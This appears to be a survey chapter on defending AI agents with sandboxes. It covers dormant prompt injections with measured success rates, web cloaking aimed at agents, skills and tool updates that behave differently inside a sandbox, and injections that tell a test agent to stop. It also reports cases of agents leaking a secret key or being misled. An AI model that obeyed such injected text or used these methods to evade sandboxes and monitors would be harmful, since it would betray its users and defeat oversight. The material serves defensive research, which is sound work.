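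In a test on 111 evasive and 119 ordinary samples, the strictest useful threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. At that threshold, the system flagged 5,835 of 110,005 new samples, about 5%. Of those, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical computers but not in any of the conventional sandboxes. The true number of evasive samples was probably well above 5,835, since the threshold missed almost 60% of them in the first test.

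Neither system can detect malware that shows no malicious behavior in any test environment. Kirat and colleagues' system could not handle programs that stall for longer than the test, and the known remedy required the detailed monitoring that they had removed from their physical machines.

### Forcing a program down other paths

*X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) runs a program repeatedly, each time overriding the outcomes of a few different branches, the points where a condition decides which code runs next. If a program steals passwords only when it finds a certain browser, X-Force can make it run the theft code without the browser. X-Force fills in missing inputs with random values and supplies memory when the program would otherwise crash.

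The researchers tried this on ten malware samples and counted the library functions (ready-made routines for jobs such as opening files) that each method revealed. Across the ten samples, the counts total 361 for ordinary runs, 578 for a standard tool that reads the code, and 812 for X-Force. Human analysts had already written a report on one of the samples. In about five hours and 800 runs, X-Force found several behaviours missing from that report, including a command to delete every file on the disk. Waiting for the attacker's server to send that command would not have worked, because the server was already offline.

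On ordinary benchmark programs, X-Force ran 473 times slower on average than the monitoring tool it builds on. It can also follow paths that are impossible in real use. For example, a backup program that deletes old files only after checking for a copy might appear to destroy data when forced past the check. Peng and colleagues interpreted the malware results by hand and included no benign programs in that test, so X-Force's output is better evidence of what code could do than of whether it is malicious.

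### Treating probing as evidence

Malware may reveal itself by checking whether it is in a sandbox. Kirat and Vigna (2015), in *MalGene*, automated the extraction of evasion signatures, which lets defenders search for these checks. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, recommend a similar approach to testing AI agents, which is to treat repeated checks of system properties, timing or tool behaviour as a sign of risk and to limit what an agent can find out.

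An item that probes its surroundings is worth testing further, but probing alone is a poor reason to reject it, because ordinary software does it too. Sui and colleagues point out that their checks use functions that legitimate programs call at startup, so flagging those calls could cause many false alarms, though they did not measure how many. A setup script in a harmless skill may also look up the operating system and the installed software.

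An instruction injected into an email can inspect a computer only through the agent that reads it. If the agent uses a tool to do this, the sandbox will record the call. This may make some kinds of probing easier to notice in written instructions than in compiled malware.

### Why no detector can be perfect

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. If such a procedure D existed, a program could run D on itself, then do nothing if D classified it as a virus and spread if D didn't. D would be wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist. Moser and colleagues note the more general result that no method can decide for all code whether it shows a given behaviour.

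A sandbox that runs a file and returns a verdict is also a procedure, so it must return the wrong verdict for some program. The proof also means a vendor can't promise to catch all malware without ever flagging a harmless file.

However, the proof doesn't show how often a detector will fail on the files that people actually receive. A detector can also avoid misses by rejecting everything it can't show to be safe, though this causes more false alarms. It can return "unresolved", as *SkillSentry* does, or accept only simple formats that it can check completely. The proof also doesn't prevent a company from blocking a harmful action when it happens.

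The proof applies directly to scripts in a skill. The more practical limit for the invoice email is still that nobody can test every setting in which an assistant might read it.

### What carries over to agents

The most transferable lesson is to vary the test environment. Aonzo and colleagues advise running the same tasks in several versions of it and reporting the worst result. Suppose an email hijacks an assistant in 30% of runs in one setting and never in four others. The average is 6%, but a company whose setup matches the first needs to know about the 30%. They also recommend repeating tests at unpredictable times after deployment, which could catch a skill whose server was offline when the marketplace first tested it.

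Disarm's formula needs changing before it will work on agents. Much of the variation in malware was superficial, such as random file names, and Disarm could filter it out. After filtering, only 8% of the hand-checked samples varied by more than 0.1 within a sandbox. An agent's decision to obey an injection can itself vary from run to run. If the agent obeys in one of three runs in one setting and in none of the runs in another, the difference within the first setting is about as large as the difference between the two settings. Subtracting one from the other then gives a score of about zero. As with control runs, it works better to compare how often the agent obeys in each setting over many runs.

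A tester could use forced execution only on code, such as a script in a skill, because code has a definite set of branches. A natural-language instruction to act "when the report looks sensitive" leaves the model to decide what counts as sensitive, and a tester can't reverse that decision at any single point in the text. Removing the condition from the sentence gives the model a different input, which may change its other decisions too. Even the fully obedient test agent that Ji and colleagues suggest would depend on a model to recognise the instructions.

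## How untrusted content can pass an agent sandbox

A tester can't force a model past a condition written in ordinary language, so the tester has to create circumstances that meet the condition during the run or find it by reading the content. Attackers can also send the tester a harmless version of a web page, write code that acts only outside the sandbox, or tell the test agent to stop before it reaches the payload.

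### Instructions that wait

Suppose the extra line in the invoice email tells the assistant to send the contracts only after the user's next message. A sandbox that stops once the assistant has entered the invoice in the accounts would record no harmful action. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of injection an explosive prompt because it stays dormant until a condition chosen by the attacker is met.

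The experiment used 896 pairs of injections on AgentDojo. Both injections in a pair had the same harmful goal and appeared in the same document, but one told the agent to act immediately and the other told it to act when the user's next message contained a trigger. In the first turn of each run, the agent read the document while doing a harmless task. In the second, the user sent a routine message that contained the trigger. An attack succeeded if the agent made the harmful tool call and the call ran.

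| Agent's model | Immediate instruction succeeded | Dormant instruction succeeded | Dormant instruction acted before the second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
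| Average | 2.4% | 16.5% | 1.9% |

The last column shows what a sandbox would have caught if it had stopped after the first task. Immediate instructions had the same second turn as dormant ones and never succeeded in it, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain why dormant instructions succeeded more often.

Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that models refuse instructions that override the user's request but may follow conditional ones because they seem to add to it. They also tested a version of Llama that Meta had trained to resist injections. It obeyed none of the immediate instructions but 11.8% of the dormant ones, always after the trigger. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, which the model had been trained to trust more than new tool output.

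Even the fully compliant test agent that Ji and colleagues propose wouldn't solve this problem, because it would also follow the condition and wait. The small Llama model often acted too early, which would help a sandbox expose the attack, but a defender can't rely on a model making that mistake.

The gap was larger on nine commercial products, eight of them coding agents and the other Google Assistant. Dormant instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, compared with at most 3% for immediate ones. These figures are rough. Each product had only 30 trials of each kind, so a measured rate of 43% could mean a true rate from 27% to 61%. Most of the coding agents also used small models, and better-written immediate instructions might have narrowed the gap.

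### Reading for the condition

A dormant instruction is harder to trigger than an immediate one, but it may be easier to find by reading, because the text already contains both the condition and the harmful action, which together make a long, distinctive sentence. Szczepaniak and colleagues built DeFuse, a detector that looks for such sentences before the document reaches the agent.

DeFuse splits a document into overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the previous one. A small model converts each window into numbers, and a linear classifier uses them to score how much the window resembles a conditional injection. The document's score is its highest window score. This takes about a millisecond for a short document.

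The researchers trained DeFuse on ordinary emails and computer-generated dormant instructions. They also retrained two existing classifiers on dormant instructions. The table below gives recall on a set of documents at a threshold that flags 1% of benign ones. The last column shows how often dormant instructions still succeeded against an AgentDojo agent built on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | Recall as released | Recall after training on dormant instructions | Attack success with the trained detector |
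|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| DeFuse | – | 99.6% | 25.8% |

DeFuse did best on the documents and worst on the agent. Many harmless tool outputs scored as high as attacks, so the developers couldn't set a threshold that flagged 1% of them. The nearest available threshold flagged 0.10% and let most attacks through. At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless outputs, attack success fell to 3.0%. But an agent that reads ten outputs during a task would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

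Long documents cause more false alarms because they contain more windows. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows would trigger at least one 98% of the time. In the tests, a threshold set to flag 5% of benign emails flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports. To keep the rate at 5% for each document, the operator has to adjust the threshold to the document's length, so that the chance of a false alarm in each window is about 0.13% for a 200-word email and 0.004% for a typical government report.

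DeFuse caught 88.0% of dormant instructions with wording that was not in its training data, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who rewrites the condition until it passes, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that such an attacker would often succeed. Real invoices also contain many legitimate conditions, such as late-payment fees, so a company should measure the false-positive rate on its own mail before using such a detector.

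Even with these errors, reading can catch an attack that a short run would miss completely.

### Longer and staged runs

After the first task, a sandbox can send routine follow-up messages, change the date and give the agent another job in the same session. In the AgentDojo tests, the most effective triggers were remarks users commonly make at the end of a conversation. A tester can easily add a few such remarks to every run.

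Less common conditions are harder to cover. Testing every combination of five follow-up messages, four dates and six later tasks takes 120 runs, and more if the tester repeats runs to allow for random variation. An attacker could also tie the condition to a particular company or to the user's role. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe such targeted conditions but did not test them. A company can reproduce its own setting in a sandbox, but a skill marketplace has to guess which customer an attacker might target.

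The agent may also lose a dormant instruction during a long session, for example when its software summarises earlier messages to save space. The tests had only two turns, so they don't show how long an instruction can stay dormant and still work.

Some agents save notes for future sessions, which lets an injection last much longer. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injections, points out that a rule from an invoice can affect later tasks. The agent may then trust the rule because it comes from the agent's own memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that planted goals work best when they look like useful background, such as a user's preference. A goal unrelated to today's task may become relevant when the user asks for something else next week.

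Deleting the sandbox after each test protects the next test, but it also deletes any rule the content saved in the agent's memory before that rule can take effect. To catch such rules, the tester can keep the memory for several more tasks. A quicker method, which doesn't require waiting for harm, is to compare the memory before and after the run and review any new entry that came from the suspect content. But an assistant may have good reason to remember something from an email, such as a supplier's new address, so someone has to decide which entries are acceptable.

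### Web pages that differ by visitor

A sandbox verdict on a web page applies only to the version the sandbox received. In cloaking, a web server identifies its visitors and sends some of them a different version. The Hacker News describes cloaking aimed at AI agents as a variation on an old trick for manipulating search rankings, in which a site shows search engines one page and people another.

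Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a test site that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a page that required a secret key from the user's computer before they could read the documentation. The coding tool Cursor disclosed the key with each of the three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent then received the real documentation and could finish the job, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. This small demonstration covered only one scenario, but it shows that checking the page in a normal browser can miss the attack.

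A cloaked page can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five invented job candidates, one of whom had a web page that showed AI systems an exaggerated résumé. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100, the highest of the five. When the researchers gave the same model saved copies of the pages that people see, the candidate scored 26 and came last. The other four scores didn't change, so the different résumé almost certainly caused the drop.

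The safest way to check a page is to download it once, as the production agent would, and save the response. The sandbox tests the saved copy, and if the copy passes, the production agent reads it instead of visiting the site again. If a security scanner downloads the page separately, the server may recognise the scanner and send it a harmless version.

The scanner and the agent can receive different text even when the server sends every visitor the same page. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) placed identifiable text on websites to find out how AI chatbots obtain their content. Many of the chatbots seemed to use search-engine results instead of visiting the sites. A scanner that downloads the live page would then check text that the chatbot never reads.

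A saved copy works well for an article but poorly for a page that changes as the agent uses it. To book a flight, an agent needs current prices and has to submit forms, and each response may contain new text. The operator would have to check every response before the agent continues, or let the agent read some unchecked. A saved copy also wouldn't help with the exaggerated résumé, which contains no instruction and leads to no forbidden action. Only a comparison with the version that people see would expose the exaggeration.

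*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops treat shopping agents, mentions an open-source program that already makes such comparisons. It requests a shop's pages under several AI identities and compares each result with what a browser receives. A difference doesn't prove an attack, because a shop may have harmless reasons to give agents a simpler page. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) also cites earlier findings that automating a browser changes what websites serve.

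Zychlinski also suggests making agents look more like human visitors, so that a server can't easily single them out. That could put agents in conflict with site owners who want to know when an AI is visiting. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a lawsuit between a retailer and the developer of a shopping agent that did not announce itself as an AI. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the retailer's preliminary injunction, and the legal position is unsettled, according to the study.

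Nobody appears to have measured how often websites show injections only to agents. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive that stores the version of each page sent to its own crawler, so they couldn't see what an agent would have received. They describe cloaking to keep agents away from a site's content as recent and not yet widespread. Google's search for injections has a similar limit, since it focused on static websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

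Most real campaigns that researchers have documented hide text in the page itself. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reports on two that the security company Zscaler found. One used fake software documentation to make coding agents pay $3 for a worthless licence key. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. A sandbox using any of the other 22 would have recorded no payment, even with an exact copy of the page.

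The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate when they saw it alone, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. A sandbox that gives its agent a trusted reference could therefore pass a page that would fool an agent without that reference.

### Code that recognises the sandbox

A skill or tool can check its surroundings before it acts, as ordinary malware does. *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes an update that did this, passing the sandbox and then attacking in ordinary use. The auditor that missed it was adapted from SkillDetonate and was otherwise accurate. It raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious tool updates and in none of the 30 tests of benign ones, even when the code was hard to read.

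SkillDetonate might not make the same mistake, but a perfect score on attacks that act every time is weak evidence that it would catch attacks that check their environment first.

Varying the environment also helps here, but each extra environment slows testing. Testers also can't remove every difference between a sandbox and a production system, because the agent needs real access in production, while a sandbox must keep out real secrets and prevent outside harm. An attacker needs only one reliable difference to recognize the sandbox.

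*Beyond Prompt Injection* also recommends restricting what a tool may do in production. A text-formatting tool with no access to login keys can't steal them, even if it waits until the test ends. This protection doesn't depend on the sandbox finding the payload, but it is weaker for tools that need broad access, such as an email tool that must send some messages to outside addresses.

### Instructions to the test agent

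To pass a sandbox, ordinary malware must detect it or wait until the test ends. Content written for agents can use these methods too, but it can also include instructions for the test agent to stop, skip a step or report that everything is fine.

Some web pages already contain text that, if a test agent obeyed it, could keep the agent from reaching a payload further down the page or in a linked file. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,181 injections, on 1,025 pages from five hosts, that tell an AI reader to end its work with an error. Another 458 injections, all from one host, include an instruction to reject any further instructions. Whoever wrote these injections probably meant them for scrapers rather than security tests.

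An agent's own report is also poor evidence of what happened, because hostile text may have influenced the report and the agent may not know what a tool did. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a maliciously updated text-cleaning tool also overwrote an unrelated file in all 700 runs. The agent still returned the correct cleaned text in 698 of them, so checking the tool's output in those runs would not have revealed the overwrite.

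A sandbox should therefore base its verdict on recorded effects, as SkillDetonate and *SkillSentry* do, but it shouldn't check only for the attacker's intended result. In another test, the malicious update added instructions to the tool's description. The target file changed in 42.4% of runs but contained the attacker's exact text in only 14.4%. Checking only for that text would have missed about two-thirds of the unauthorised changes.

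Asking a second model to judge the log doesn't fully avoid the problem. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that an injection stays in the recorded run even when the agent resists it, so a model that reads the complete log is as exposed to the attacker's text as any other LLM judge. If fixed rules check only the recorded effects, the attacker's wording can't change the verdict.

Recorded effects can correct a false report, but they can't show what a skipped step would have done, so the sandbox also has to check that the run got far enough. For the invoice email, the amount and due date should appear in the accounts. For a skill, the agent should have opened the files and run the scripts that the task needs. If the run didn't get far enough, the verdict should be "unresolved", as in *SkillSentry*, and the tester can run the item again with another model.

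An early end doesn't prove an attack, because legitimate skills often tell an agent to stop if a file is missing or to skip a step on some systems. Checking for early ends also misses cases where the agent finishes the whole advertised task and leaves out only the step with the payload. Reading the text helps because an instruction to stop or ignore a file remains visible there even if the agent obeyed it.

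### Changes after approval

An item can also be harmless when the sandbox tests it and become dangerous later. *Beyond Prompt Injection* tested seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All of them could run a tool's updated code under permissions that the user had granted to the old version. Malicious updates succeeded in 97.6% of tasks, and the agents still completed 95.9% of the legitimate work.

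The researchers recommend tying approval to the exact code the reviewer examined. The system can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, and require a new review whenever the files' hash changes. This catches every change but doesn't show whether it is harmful, so even a small bug fix has to wait for another review.

Accepting updates because they closely resemble the approved version did not reliably separate malicious updates from legitimate ones. The researchers measured how much the files had changed in three malicious updates and 40 legitimate ones. A limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 legitimate ones, while a limit loose enough to allow every legitimate update let two malicious ones through.

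A skill can also behave differently after testing even if its hash still matches. It may download new instructions each time it runs, or change its behaviour on a date after the marketplace's test. The marketplace can block downloads from unapproved addresses and retest skills at irregular intervals, but an attack that starts between two tests can still reach users.

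## Cost, delay and combining reading with running

Retesting an item at irregular intervals, changing the environment and repeating runs all make a sandbox harder to evade, but each takes more machine time and model calls. Marketplaces and companies therefore have to decide which items to run and which to leave to a scanner that only reads them.

### What one test costs

Ji and colleagues measured SkillDetonate's average cost per skill, and *SkillSentry* reports costs for 200 skills from SkillTrustBench. *Beyond Prompt Injection* gives averages over 12 sandbox audits of a tool working on long documents. All three also give figures for detectors that read content without running it.

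| Source of the figures | Method | Time per item | Model use per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | SkillDetonate (runs) | 153 s | 14,100 tokens |
| | Prompted agent (reads) | 38 s | 2,600 tokens |
| | Cisco's scanner (reads) | 21 s | 5,600 tokens |
| *SkillSentry* | *SkillSentry* (runs) | 119 s | 188,000 input tokens |
| | Cisco, with a language model (reads) | 51 s | 9,000 input tokens |
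| | Skill Vetter in OpenClaw (reads) | 22 s | 3,100 input tokens |
| | Cisco, static rules (reads) | 4 s | none |
| *Beyond Prompt Injection* | Sandbox audit (runs) | 113 s | $0.0070 |
| | Code review by a language model (reads) | 18 s | $0.0046 |

Running a skill took roughly two to seven times as long as having a language model read it, and about 30 times as long as checking it with static rules. The three sandboxes took similar amounts of time, but *SkillSentry* used about 13 times as many tokens as SkillDetonate. SkillDetonate runs a skill once and applies fixed rules, while *SkillSentry* runs it four times for each suspicion and also uses a language model to plan the tests, simulate the environment and review the results.

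Input tokens also add up quickly in any long run, because the agent normally sends its whole context to the model again at every step. If each of n steps adds c tokens, the total input is c × n(n + 1)/2. An agent that adds 500 tokens at each of 20 steps ends with a context of 10,000 tokens but has sent 105,000 in total. Part of the gap between the two systems may also come from how tokens were counted, since Ji and colleagues give one figure without separating input from output.

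Time and token use also depend on which skills are tested. On 200 skills from HarmfulSkillBench, *SkillSentry* needed 52 seconds and 51,000 input tokens per skill, less than half of what it needed on SkillTrustBench.

The audits in *Beyond Prompt Injection* took 6.3 times as long as code review but cost 1.5 times as much in model fees. Both ratios are rough because the code review figures come from earlier reviews rather than the same 12 tasks. The fees are estimates based on list prices and omit the discounts providers often give for repeated input.

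A marketplace can afford to run every skill once. At these rates, running 100,000 skills would cost about $700 in model fees, compared with about $460 to read them. With SkillDetonate, the runs would take 177 days on one machine, or less than two days on 100 machines. Even *SkillSentry*'s 19 billion input tokens would cost about $5,600 at an assumed price of $0.30 per million.

Repeated runs can make detection much slower. If an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, SkillDetonate would need 14 runs, or about 36 minutes, to have a 95% chance of catching it. At a success rate of 1%, the same chance would require 299 runs, which would take almost 13 hours for one skill.

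### From 98,380 skills to 157

One large search for malicious skills used a cheap filter to choose what to run. In January 2026, the team behind *Do Not Mention This to the User* collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. **Static triage.** The team defined 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running a script. Text-matching rules searched the code and instructions, and GPT-5.2 also read the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.
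2. **Sandbox runs.** Each candidate went into an isolated container with fake login keys. The team started it through its documented entry points and with inputs written by GPT-5.2, three to five times with varying inputs and a limit of 60 seconds. A skill went on to the next stage if it sent out a fake key, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden functions or tried to gain extra privileges. There were 762 such skills.
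3. **Manual review.** Two researchers separately examined the logs and code and compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable. They confirmed 157.

The registries later removed all 157. More than half (85) came from a single publisher who imitated well-known brands.

The whole process took about 72 hours on one 64-core server, so the filter may not have been essential for saving computer time. With 64 containers running at once and four full minutes per skill, running all 98,380 skills would have taken about 100 hours, compared with less than five for the candidates. The filter was probably more useful for reducing human work. On manual review, the two researchers rejected almost four in five of the sandbox's flags, mostly because the skills were harmless tools for jobs such as security testing or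 managing passwords. Without the filter, they might have had thousands more flagged skills to review.

The team reports 99.6% precision for the combined process on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. But it drew the malicious skills from the 157 that the same process had already confirmed, so the test provides little evidence about attacks the process misses. Because the test used equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, it is also weak evidence of precision in a marketplace where malicious skills are rare.

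### How rare attacks turn into false alarms

The 157 confirmed skills make up 0.16% of the collection. If π is the share of items that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a sandbox has the 97% recall and 2% false-positive rate that Ji and colleagues report for their main benchmark. Among 100,000 skills, 160 would be malicious at the 0.16% rate, and the sandbox would catch about 155 of them. It would also flag about 2,000 of the 99,840 benign skills, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 540 hours to check them all.

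For half of its alarms to be correct, the sandbox could flag at most about one in 640 benign skills. Nobody has shown that an agent sandbox can achieve a rate this low, and the 50 benign skills in SkillDetonate's tests are far too few to measure it.

The result depends heavily on how common malicious skills are, and estimates differ widely. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, two researchers read a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and classed 93.2% as containing triggers that the 60-second runs had not activated. If all skills with such triggers were malicious, about 4% of the whole collection would be malicious, rather than 0.16%.

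That is probably too high. A condition in a script does not prove bad intent. Also, only 4.9% of the sample were legitimate security tools, yet most of the 605 skills that the sandbox flagged and the reviewers rejected were benign tools, and those alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed candidates.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, selected 6,309 skills for sandbox runs without first filtering for suspicious ones. About one in twenty received a threat verdict, roughly 30 times the rate of confirmed attacks in the earlier study. The two rates measure different things, because Pandey and colleagues count any skill whose threat score is above a threshold and had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand. They also deliberately left out the most and least popular skills.

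The table shows what the same sandbox would produce among 100,000 skills at three rates.

| Share of skills that are malicious | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 155 | 1,997 | 7% |
| 1% | 970 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 5% | 4,850 | 1,900 | 72% |

The number of false alarms barely changes with the number of attacks, so a marketplace can estimate its reviewers' workload without knowing how many attacks to expect. But it can't tell in advance how many of the alarms will be real attacks.

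### What a cheap filter saves and what it loses

A filter in front of the sandbox reduces the number of runs and false alarms. But attacks that the filter passes as harmless never reach the sandbox, so the recall of the whole system can't be higher than the filter's. If the filter flags half of the malicious skills and the sandbox detects 97% of those, the system detects 48.5%.

The next table continues the example of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious. Three of the filters send 4.4% of benign skills to the sandbox, which is close to the share in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The other filter uses the rates Truong-Le and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner in its default configuration.

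| Filter's recall | Benign skills sent to the sandbox | Sandbox runs | True alarms | False alarms | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100,000 | 155 | 1,997 | 5 |
| 91% (Cisco's scanner) | 55% | 55,058 | 141 | 1,098 | 19 |
| 90% | 4.4% | 4,537 | 140 | 88 | 20 |
| 50% | 4.4% | 4,473 | 78 | 88 | 82 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4,409 | 16 | 88 | 144 |

A filter with 90% recall that sends few benign skills to the sandbox would avoid more than 95% of the runs and false alarms, while missing only 15 of the 155 attacks that the sandbox alone would catch. Cisco's scanner has similar recall but avoids fewer than half of the runs.

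The estimate of 88 false alarms is probably too low. It assumes that the sandbox flags 2% of any benign skills it receives, but a filter selects skills that use passwords, networks and shell commands, which are also more likely to set off a sandbox. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the sandbox flagged about 15% of the candidates that the team did not confirm. At that rate, the 4,393 benign skills in the example would cause about 640 false alarms.

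A filter's recall can also collapse when attackers adapt to it, and an attacker who gets past the filter doesn't have to beat the sandbox. The recall of Cisco's scanner collapsed when Ji and colleagues disguised real malicious skills. *Beyond Prompt Injection* found the same weakness in a code reviewer built on a language model. The reviewer rejected 98.3% of malicious tool updates when their code was readable, but only 6.7% after software that protects code from copying had made it unreadable.

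A skill's declared permissions can't replace a good filter. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills declared any permissions, and 59% of those understated what their files could do. Sending every skill with a powerful capability to the sandbox would be safer but would save little, since seven in ten have at least one.

Some designs use two thresholds, so that the filter only makes the easy decisions. *SkillsMetric* (2026) proposes static rules that process more than 100 skills a second and block those with very high scores. A language model, which handles about one skill a second, reviews the roughly 2% that the rules can't classify with confidence. This cuts the cost about 50-fold compared with using the model on every skill. A sandbox then contains what the skills do when they run. The saving comes from clearing almost every low-scoring skill without language-model review,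 so an attack with a low score reaches the sandbox unnoticed.

Detectors for Windows malware use the same approach. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a detector that stops as soon as a lightweight stage reaches high enough confidence. It sends only the doubtful files to a sandbox, whose result is final. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) uses language models to sort programs into benign, suspicious and malicious without running them. The models that missed the fewest attacks also sent many more harmless programs on for further analysis. An operator setting the lower threshold has to weigh missed attacks against unnecessary analysis.

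To find out what a filter misses, an operator has to run some of the items it cleared. *Do Not Mention This to the User* left 94,093 skills unflagged and examined only a small sample of them, to obtain 150 benign examples for its tests. Even if a random sample of 150 contained no malicious skills, up to 2% of the rest could be malicious, or about 1,900 skills. SkillDetonate could run 1,000 randomly chosen cleared skills in less than two days on one machine. If none were malicious, the operator could conclude that the rate among cleared skills was at most about 0.3%, at least for attacks the sandbox can trigger.

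### Letting a model weigh both kinds of evidence

A system can also both read and run every item and combine the results, instead of using reading to decide what to run. The pipeline by Truong-Le and colleagues does this for skills. It first checks each skill with 58,674 static rules. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then tries the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, and a group of agents built on Qwen models weighs all the evidence and gives a verdict.

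The team gave the same Qwen models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 benign skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding the sandbox evidence removed most false alarms and caught more attacks. When only the static findings were added, the models labelled far too few skills malicious. The static rules were designed for general malware detection, not for skills. One large group of them raised an average of 106 alerts on each benign skill and 60 on each malicious one, so a long list of alerts did not indicate an attack.

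Adding the static findings to the sandbox evidence led to the detection of only five more malicious skills, with no detections lost. If the static findings made no real difference, a five-to-none split in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in 16.

The sandbox's own contribution is also uncertain, because the agent that runs the skill, Claude Opus 4.8, is instructed to skip dangerous steps and record why. Its record therefore includes its own assessment of the skill, which may be better than the Qwen models' assessments. Some of the improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 could come from that assessment rather than from running the skill. A fairer test would also let Claude Opus 4.8 read the skills without running them and give its notes to the Qwen models.

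Truong-Le and colleagues also compare their pipeline with Cisco's scanner using its optional language model. Both caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, but Cisco's scanner flagged 40 of the 60 benign ones and the pipeline flagged only five. Some of that gap may come from model size, because Cisco's scanner used a model with 8 billion parameters and the pipeline's main model had 122 billion. The drop from 21 false alarms to five in the table above is a better comparison of reading and running, because the same models assessed the evidence in both cases.

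Five false alarms on 60 benign skills are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% to 18%. Each skill was run in the sandbox only once. At the measured rates and a prevalence of 0.16%, fewer than 2% of the pipeline's alarms would be correct.

In one of the false alarms, the final judge overrode the sandbox result. A skill called research-lookup told users to install a vendor's software by downloading and running a script, and it used a key for the online service that it was built to query. The sandbox gave it a score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour, and one of the agents' findings was that the installation step was benign. The final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92. Under fixed rules like SkillDetonate's, a model could not override the record of the run in this way, though the rules may also flag a legitimate installation if nobody has approved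 its source.

Combining reading with running can also fail completely. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a malicious update that acted only outside the sandbox passed all ten audits, half with readable code and half with protected code. The code reviewer blocked the readable version but allowed the protected one, so an attacker who both protected the code and made it act only outside the sandbox would have got past both detectors. Each version was reviewed only once, but the reason for the failure is clear, since a reviewer has to understand the code to judge it and a sandbox can only catch a payload that acts during the test.

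A policy that rejects unreadable code would have stopped this update. A package scanner called SkillSpector does that, and in the study it rejected all three protected malicious updates, but also all 20 legitimate updates with the same protection.

### Where a delay of minutes is acceptable

Checking skills before they are installed is probably the best use for a sandbox. A marketplace can test a new skill before listing it, when no user is waiting, and thousands of users can then rely on the same result. Ji and colleagues consider SkillDetonate's 153 seconds acceptable for this reason. A marketplace can also justify more runs for a popular skill, because the cost per user is lower and a missed attack would do more damage.

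Sharing the cost of a test is harder with email, because each invoice email may have only one recipient. But if the company receives 1,000 emails a day, testing each one for 153 seconds would need only two machines, and the model fees would be about $7 a day at the rate in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. If the sandbox had the same 2% false-positive rate on email as SkillDetonate has on skills, it would hold back about 20 harmless emails a day.

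The delay need not affect the people who read the mail. A company could deliver the invoice to its human recipient immediately and withhold it from the assistant until the test ends. A few minutes matter little for an invoice due next month, but they could make an assistant useless for messages about a meeting that is about to start.

Such a test is too slow for live browsing. An agent that reads ten pages during a task would have to wait about 19 minutes if each page needed a 113-second audit. The operator can't test the pages in advance either, because many of them depend on what the agent has just searched for or entered. A fast classifier such as BrowseSafe-Guard fits better and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with about $7 for the audits. One-step tests such as MELON are another option.

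An operator could also let the agent keep reading and delay only actions that are hard to reverse. For example, before a browsing agent pays an invoice, it may be reasonable to wait two minutes for a sandbox to test the page the invoice came from. None of these studies measures how well this would work.

### Reusing a verdict until something changes

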